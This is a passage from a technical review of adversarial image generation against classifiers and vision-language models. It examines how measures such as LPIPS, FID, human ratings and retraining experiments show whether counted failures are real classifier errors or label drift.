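LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′))‖²

The weights w_l come from training on people's judgements of similarity. Because the formula averages over the whole picture, replacing a small dog in a large field with a fox changes the label but hardly changes the distance. Mirroring a photograph of a cat can produce a large distance without changing the label. LPIPS was one of 15 measures that Fazlija and colleagues compared with people's ratings of the attacked pictures. TOPIQ followed the ratings most consistently, but its rank correlation with them was 0.46 for one attack and less than 0.3 for the other five. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure and the ratings put the pictures in the same order.

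FID doesn't judge single pictures at all. It compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of a network's features in two sets of pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Suppose a set contains 500 pictures from cat prompts and 500 from dog prompts, and a search turns every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat. The set as a whole may look the same, so its FID may not change, even though no picture now matches its intended label.

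Fazlija and colleagues found that a version of this distance with newer features ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to human ratings. NCF, which recolours photographs, had the best distance (147) but the worst human rating (−1.69), while AdvPP had the worst distance (1,865) but the best rating (−0.52). Set size may explain part of this, because such distances tend to be larger for small sets, and AdvPP succeeded on only 241 photographs, compared with about 2,700 for NCF.

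### Judges that share the classifier's errors

A second classifier can check the label, but it may reject images that still match the label and accept images that have drifted from it. Suppose a search produces 100 counted successes, of which 60 are errors by the target classifier and 40 are drifted images. A second classifier that closely resembles the target repeats half of the 60 errors, so it wrongly rejects 30 images. It correctly rejects 38 of the 40 drifted images and wrongly accepts the other 2. It therefore accepts 32 images in total, and the tester concludes that the target classifier made about half as many errors as it really did.

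If the judge is part of the search objective, the bias goes the other way. When a search continues until each picture passes the judge, all 100 pictures will pass, however many have drifted from their label. Zhu and colleagues reward CLIP similarity during their search, so CLIP can't serve as an independent judge of the results. Song and colleagues' auxiliary classifier has the same problem, and *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that passing it doesn't guarantee that a picture looks realistic to people.

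A language model that can read images has less in common with the target classifier. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. This cost up to $4.90 per attack, compared with about £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. It rated 94.7% of the NCF pictures as modified, but only 29.5% of the AdvPP pictures. Newer models may do better. The test was about visible tampering, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have named the objects.

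### InSUR

Hu and colleagues presented InSUR (instruction uncertainty reduction) at NeurIPS 2025. The system starts from an instruction such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". It leaves the text unchanged and searches by changing the latent during denoising.

Taking the gradient from the half-finished picture avoids the long path through every denoising step, which the researchers blame for SD-NAE's drift. But the gradient's direction can change from one step to the next, so early changes may do nothing for the final result. InSUR's sampler, ResAdv-DDIM, instead makes a rough preview of the finished picture at each attacked step:

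1. From the current latent z_t, the program takes a few large denoising steps, usually no more than four, to reach the preview g(z_t).
2. It passes the preview to the classifier and computes how to change z_t so that the classifier's loss L rises.
3. It adjusts z_t and repeats, stopping early if the attack already looks likely to succeed.
4. It keeps z_t within a set distance of the latent from an unattacked run.
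5. It takes one ordinary denoising step, f, and starts again.

In one line, with Δ as the size of the ordinary step:

z_(t−Δ) = f(argmax over z_t of L(F(g(z_t))))

Against the network ViT-B, the success rate was 43.3% without previews, 54.7% with one-step previews and 60.1% with previews of up to four steps.

The unattacked run also produces a companion picture, which Hu and colleagues use in their success rate:

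relative success rate = (pairs with a correct companion and a successful attack) / (pairs with a correct companion)

If the classifier labels 80 of 100 unattacked companions correctly and the attack succeeds on 60 of those 80, the relative success rate is 75%. This excludes failures that would have happened without the attack, but it can make a result look more general than it is. InSUR's version for three-dimensional objects has a relative success rate of 92.2%, but the classifier recognized only 21.5% of the unattacked objects, so the rate applies to about a fifth of them.

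The broader labels, such as "boat" for a canoe, come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Hu and colleagues manually removed labels that were too general, chose the most specific remaining label on each path, and dropped any that fell under another chosen label. The table gives average results over six classifiers for attacks made against a ResNet-50. LPIPS is the distance between the attacked picture and its companion.

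| Attack | Success, ordinary labels | Success, broad labels | LPIPS, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (pixel attack) | 41.5% | 22.8% | 0.201 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.457 |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.023 |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.031 |

SD-NAE has a much higher success rate than VENOM with ordinary labels but a slightly lower one with broad labels, so the choice of labels can change which attack looks better. The different prompts may contribute to this reversal. InSUR has the highest success rate with both kinds of label.

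SD-NAE's images also scored slightly higher than InSUR's on CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality (0.841 compared with 0.815), although they differed much more from their companion images. A high quality score therefore isn't evidence that an image still matches its label.

InSUR's small LPIPS distance is better evidence. It is about a tenth of the average for a plain InstructPix2Pix edit, so the attacked picture probably still shows what its companion shows. But in this test a classifier, not a person, labeled the companion. The attack also works partly through local changes, such as fog around a castle, which could affect what people recognize even when the average distance is small.

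### A husky called a malamute, or a minivan

A wrong dog breed is weaker evidence against a classifier than a wrong kind of thing. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 pictures from a prompt for a husky. To a dog expert, 950 look like huskies and 50 like malamutes, a similar breed. None of them contains a vehicle. The classifier gives these wrong answers, compared with the prompt:

| Classifier's answer | Picture shows a husky | Picture shows a malamute |
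|---|---|---|
| "Malamute" | 30 | 40 |
| "Minivan" | 5 | 0 |

The ordinary count gives 75 successes, but only 35 of them are classifier errors. When the classifier answers "malamute", it is right more than half the time, because the generator also confuses the two breeds and has drawn a malamute by mistake. All five "minivan" answers are wrong, which anyone can confirm by looking, but most people can't reliably tell the two breeds apart.

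With "dog" as the broad label, only the five minivan answers count as successes. That removes all 40 false successes but also 30 real errors, which matter to someone testing an app that identifies breeds. Broad labels also don't help when the picture no longer shows anything in the broad class. If the search turns the husky into a person and the classifier answers with an item of clothing, the attack counts as a success under either set of labels.

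### When several classifiers agree

Transfer can come from a shared weakness or from drift, and requiring more classifiers to agree can make drift the more likely explanation. In the earlier example of 60 errors and 40 drifted pictures, suppose every other classifier repeats 30% of the errors and rejects 95% of the drifted pictures. A second classifier then rejects 18 of the errors and 38 of the drifted pictures, so drift makes up 68% of the pictures that transfer. If a third classifier must also reject them, and its mistakes are independent of the second's, the share rises to 87%.

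Before testing transfer, Song and colleagues avoided the problem by removing pictures that people didn't recognize. Five other networks still labelled 77% to 95% of the remaining digits correctly. Zhu and colleagues, who didn't filter their animal pictures this way, saw far more transfer. The tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but on the digits, an attack that fooled its target almost every time still transferred poorly once the labels were reliable.

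Transfer between classifiers can be misleading, as two attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' study show. NCF fooled its target on 92.2% of the photographs, and people rated its colours as the most obviously modified. But a second classifier, ViT-B/16, still recognized 91.6% of the successful images, so most of them presumably still showed the original object. ACA fooled the target on only 42.8% of the photographs, but ViT-B/16 recognized just 34.8% of its successful images. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Its strong transfer may therefore be partly due to drift from the original object, which ratings of modification can't confirm or rule out.

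*NatADiff* deliberately adds visual features of the wrong class. If a picture of a dog gains some features of a fox, several classifiers may label it "fox", and some people might too.

Poor transfer is more informative, because if another classifier still gives the intended label, that is evidence that the class is visible. Hu and colleagues made pictures of four kinds of vehicle to fool a version of CLIP. The pictures fooled that model 97.5% of the time, but fooled the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 only 22.2% of the time. If LLaVA-1.5 would give a different label to any picture that had changed into a different vehicle, no more than about a fifth of the pictures can have drifted. But LLaVA-1.5 had only four possible answers, so it may sometimes have given the intended label by chance.

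Transfer can also occur because models share parts. On ImageNet-D, the original LLaVA chose between the correct label and one wrong label and was right 49.65% of the time, no better than guessing. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder, and three of the four models used to select the pictures were versions of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues found similar transfer when they selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, so the effect isn't limited to generated pictures. Some photographs that every model gets wrong will be mislabeled in ImageNet, so even real photographs need a human check.

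| Instrument | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind raters with free choice and "can't tell" | Drift and unclear pictures | Changes between classes that the raters can't tell apart |
| Raters who confirm a named class | Pictures that plainly lack the class | Borderline pictures and similar objects |
| CLIP score | A large mismatch between picture and text | A missing object in its usual surroundings |
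| LPIPS | Large changes from a source picture | A small change that replaces the object |
| FID | A set of pictures that looks unlike the reference set | Swapped labels and single bad pictures |
| Unattacked companion | Failures that occur without the attack | Drift that the attack adds |
| Broad labels | Confusions between similar classes | Drift out of the broad class |
| Agreement among classifiers | Quirks of one classifier | Drift, and errors that the classifiers share |

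## Tests on real photographs and after retraining

A classifier that misclassifies a generated image of a cat might still correctly classify every real photo of a cat in the same pose. To check, researchers can collect real photos that match the failure and test the classifier on them. They can also train the classifier on the generated failures and measure whether it makes fewer mistakes on real photos.

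### Stretching cats and foggy horses

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the words favoured by their genetic search also led to errors on real images. They took 50 images that Google returned for phrases containing those words, such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day", and another 50 for phrases with randomly chosen words. A ResNet-101 misclassified 21 of the first 50 (42%) and 7 of the second (14%). Because the sets were small, the true difference is probably somewhere between about 11 and 45 percentage points. Both error rates were lower than on generated images.

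The paper describes no control for how clearly the animal could be seen and leaves the experimental details to a supplement. This matters a good deal for the foggy images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of the 21 misclassified images were foggy and that people couldn't name the animal in 10 of those. Only 11 images would then count as classifier errors, or 22% of the set, and the gap to the 14% for random words could easily be due to chance. Separate error rates for animals in fog and animals stretching would have been more useful than the combined figure.

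Some labels may also be wrong, since a search engine can return a foggy field without a horse in it. The control set may contain different animals from the set it is compared with, which would produce a gap even if the words had no effect, because error rates differ between animals. On generated pictures with random words, the classifier fine-tuned on Animals-10 misclassified 11.6% of the butterflies but 53.5% of the squirrels. Some random combinations, such as a green elephant wearing glasses, hardly exist as photographs, so Google presumably returned images that matched only part of the phrase.

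A cleaner result would still apply to a condition, such as horses in fog, rather than to any one generated picture. Even if foggy horses are hard for a classifier, a particular generated picture of one may have drifted into a picture of a cow, and if they are easy, the classifier may still have been wrong about that picture for some other reason. Zhu and colleagues also printed some of their generated pictures, photographed the prints and report that the attack still worked. The effect can therefore survive a printer and a camera, although this test used photographs of prints rather than of real animals.

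Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, had already used a slightly different method to get from generated failures to real images. They gave misclassified pictures to a captioning model, then generated more pictures from its descriptions to check whether each description caused more failures than expected. They report that the failures carried over to other generators and to real images from Google. The extra round of generation is a sensible precaution because it can show, before anyone looks for photographs, that a description only happened to accompany one misclassified picture.

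### Generated pictures as search queries

An altered embedding has no matching phrase that a tester could enter into Google, so the DASH system of Augustin and colleagues uses the generated picture as the query. To make the picture, DASH adjusts the inputs to a one-step version of Stable Diffusion XL. These are two text embeddings, one from each of the generator's two text encoders, and the initial noise, which is adjusted with a tenth of the step size. After 25 steps, DASH keeps the picture with the lowest loss. This takes about 50 seconds per picture for the vision-language model PaliGemma.

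The hunt for real images then has two rounds:

1. For each of the 50 optimized pictures for an object, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the model answers "Yes, the object is there" and the detector finds no such object.
2. For each image it kept, it retrieves 50 more similar ones, leaving out near-duplicates, and applies the same two tests. It groups the survivors into clusters.

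The second round checks whether a failure repeats. One of the starting prompts for "leopard" described the cracks in a rock. The search changed the picture to one with beads, and the retrieval then found a cluster of real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma also reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, although the beads in the cluster don't have one.

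Across three models and 380 objects, DASH found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. The optimized pictures led to about 607,500 of them, and plain text queries led to the rest. The total combines results from separate searches, so it may include the same image more than once. The images are also not all real photographs, because web images include drawings, and one cluster consists of harbours built in the game Minecraft.

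To check the labels, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten random images for each object from the PaliGemma search with optimized pictures. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the errors came from a few objects that the detector handled badly. For example, it didn't count vans as cars, and it missed plush mice. The sample weights every object equally, so the error rate over the whole collection could be higher if the badly handled objects supplied many of the images.

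Results from a second model agree with the hand count. Llama 3.2 answered "Yes" for 10% of these images, and it recognizes about 80% of objects that are present. If it recognizes objects at the same rate in these images, at most about 12.5% of them contain the object.

This is strong evidence that a search through a generator can help find errors on images the generator didn't make. It doesn't give an error rate, because the program kept only images the model got wrong, and even several hundred thousand images are a tiny part of such a collection. The errors also depend on the question's wording. With eleven other wordings, PaliGemma still answered "Yes" 72% of the time on average, but it did so 31% of the time for "Is OBJ in the image?" (with the object's name in place of OBJ), a wording used in its training.

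Augustin and colleagues also used text queries alone to search for images in which a model misses an object that is present, and found that the detector was less reliable for this task. To test a classifier, someone could retrieve the photographs most similar to a broccoli picture generated before an SD-NAE search and those most similar to the picture generated after it. People would label both sets without knowing which was which. If the classifier made more errors on the second set, the search would have found something that also makes photographs hard to classify.

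### What retraining adds to the evidence

If a classifier improves on real images after training on generated failures, those failures probably had something to do with its real errors. But extra pictures can help even if no search has chosen them. A control with unoptimized pictures splits the fall in the error rate E into two parts:

E_none − E_search = (E_none − E_plain) + (E_plain − E_search)

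The first bracket is the benefit of adding ordinary generated pictures, and the second is what the search contributes.

Yeo and colleagues included such controls when they optimized placeholder words to raise a model's loss. The figures here are from the 2024 version of the work, which was published in a journal in 2025, according to their project page. In one experiment, a network called a U-Net estimated how far away each part of a room was. They generated 80,000 pictures meant to match known depth maps and trained the network further on them. In the first control, they trained it further on the original data, which rules out longer training as the explanation for any improvement. Two others used generated pictures, one with the prompt "room" and one with random embeddings instead of the optimized ones.

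The table gives the average error, multiplied by 100, on four sets of indoor images. A program added effects such as blur and fog to the two corrupted sets. Replica is a collection of digital copies of indoor spaces.

| Added training pictures | Unaltered images | Common corruptions | 3D corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Generated, prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
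| Generated, random embeddings | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Generated, optimized embeddings | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| The same, starting from a noised original | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |
| Originals in other styles, no search | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 |

With common corruptions, random embeddings didn't help, so the entire improvement came from the search. With 3D corruptions, random embeddings alone reduced the error by 0.68, out of a total reduction of 0.77. On Replica, they accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26 improvement. Comparing only the first and fourth rows would credit the search with the full improvement in all three cases.

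Starting from a noised original lowered the error further on the three harder sets, but the table has no row for random embeddings with the same noised start, so the search may not explain that gain either. The last row is a problem for the whole approach, because transferring other styles onto the training images did about as well as the best optimized pictures without any search for failures. For a second depth network, style transfer did much better on common corruptions, with an error of 2.80 compared with 3.35 on that network's own scale.

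### Wildlife cameras

The experiment with wildlife photographs comes closest to a real test of a classifier. Yeo and colleagues used about 6,000 training photographs from automatic cameras, sorted into six kinds of animal and a class for empty scenes. They added 2,224 generated pictures and tested the resulting classifier on photographs from two camera locations not used in training. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs.

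| Added pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized prompt ("a camera trap photo of" and the class) | 72.94% | 73.07% |
| Optimized against the ResNet-50 | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| Optimized against the ViT | 83.87% | 77.21% |

The ResNet-50's gain of 11 percentage points is large, but part of it may come from the optimized pictures looking more like the test photographs. These pictures came from Guided Adversarial Prompts, a version of the search that also rewards similarity to the test locations. It used 64 unlabelled photographs from each location by day and another 64 by night, while the control, an unoptimized prompt, used none.

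The ResNet-50 gained as much from pictures made to fool the ViT as from pictures made to fool the ResNet-50 itself. Either the two networks share most of their weaknesses, or their particular weaknesses mattered less than the guidance towards the test locations. The ViT's results suggest that the classifier's own errors do matter, since it gained 4 points from pictures made against it but didn't improve with pictures made against the ResNet-50. Yeo and colleagues conclude that pictures made against one network can still significantly improve another, but their results show this only for the ResNet-50.

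Yeo and colleagues report that without the guidance, the search still beat the unoptimized prompt on the wildlife photographs. On Waterbirds, it did about as well as the plain prompt "nature" when they added few pictures, and worse when they added more. The Waterbirds training images showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so the classifier needed pictures of the opposite combinations. The unguided search instead found strange styles that fooled the classifier but didn't resemble the test images, which are composites of photographed birds pasted onto photographed backgrounds.

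Drifted labels probably didn't cause this failure, because the program copies the original bird back into each generated picture. The pictures could be correctly labelled and hard for the classifier but still be of no use for this test. A lack of improvement therefore doesn't prove that the counted failures were false.

### When the training labels are wrong

Retraining can make a classifier worse when some pictures no longer match their labels. If the search turns a giraffe into an elephant and the picture keeps the label "giraffe", training penalizes the classifier for a correct answer. Suppose a fifth of the 2,224 wildlife pictures were mislabeled in this way. Then about 445 labels would be wrong, which is only 5% of the combined training set. But spread evenly over the seven classes, that is about 64 wrong labels per class, and some of these classes have as few as 50 real photographs.

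Yeo and colleagues traced some of the animals inserted into their pictures to the guidance, which rewarded similarity to photographs from the test locations. Those photographs probably contained animals, so the guidance also rewarded adding an animal to the scene. They changed the loss to prevent this, but they didn't compare classifiers trained with and without the faulty pictures, so it is unknown how much such pictures harm a classifier.

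They also left out the filter that an earlier method, ALIA, uses to remove bad pictures. ALIA writes its prompts from captions of the target photographs, then uses a classifier's confidence to spot the generator's failures. That can't work after an adversarial search, because the filter would reject the pictures the search was meant to find. ALIA's developers found that leaving out the filter lowered scores by 2 percentage points on the wildlife photographs and 1.4 on Waterbirds. The drop could be larger with optimized prompts, since ALIA's weren't designed to fool a classifier.

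Some of the optimized wildlife pictures camouflage the animals, and Yeo and colleagues added white arrows to their examples to show where they are. Even a correct label may be of limited use if nobody can see the animal, because a classifier trained on such pictures could learn either to find well-hidden animals or to guess from the surroundings.

A direct test of label drift would train the same classifier three times. The first run would use the optimized pictures with their intended labels, and the second would use the same pictures with the labels that people assign. The third would replace the drifted and unclear pictures with an equal number of clear, correctly labeled ones. If only the first run failed to improve on the unoptimized control, wrong labels would be the likely cause.

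### Searching again after retraining

If retraining had removed a general weakness, a second search should have more trouble finding failures. Yeo and colleagues ran eight rounds of searching for prompts, generating pictures and training the depth network on them. New failures became harder to find when the number of placeholder words was fixed, but the search kept finding them when more words were allowed in each round. The network got better at handling corrupted images, with the largest improvement in the first round. After eight rounds, it was about as good as after a single round with the same total number of prompts and pictures.

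TADA, the method in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), finds the real training images that a classifier doesn't learn early and generates variations meant to preserve what they show. Adding variations for only 30% to 40% of the training data improved results by up to 2.8% and worked better than adding them for all of it. TADA doesn't optimize the conditioning, so these results don't show whether an adversarial search would select useful training images.

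### Retraining on retrieved images

Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on web images that DASH had retrieved, without any generated pictures. For each object, they used 200 images that did not contain it and 400 that did. They then tested the model on DASH-B, a benchmark covering 70 objects. It has 1,341 misleading images, each of which two people agreed did not contain the object, and a similar number that do contain it. Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, while accuracy on POPE, an older benchmark, fell slightly from 87.2% to 86.4%.

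The size of the gain is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper, the untuned PaliGemma scores 62.0% on DASH-B, which would cut the improvement from 11.6 points to 6. The two figures also lead to different explanations of the gain. With the lower figure, the untuned model recognized 86.4% of the objects that were present, and fine-tuning raised this to 90.0%. With the higher figure, it recognized 97.7% before fine-tuning, so part of the improvement would come from answering "No" more often to everything.

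An earlier fine-tuning run had the second problem. It raised accuracy on clusters held back from training from 0% to 77.7%, but the share of objects recognized in standard datasets fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. After Augustin and colleagues replaced some of the images that contained the objects, recognition rose to 85.1%, but accuracy on the held-back clusters reached only 57.6%. The starting figure of 0% exaggerates both gains on the held-back clusters, because these contained only images that PaliGemma had already got wrong, and almost any change to the model would have corrected a few of them.

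The training set mixed images found with optimized pictures and images found with plain text queries. To measure what the optimization contributed, Augustin and colleagues would have to fine-tune one copy of PaliGemma on each kind, with the same number of images, and test both copies on misleading images from a source that neither search had used.
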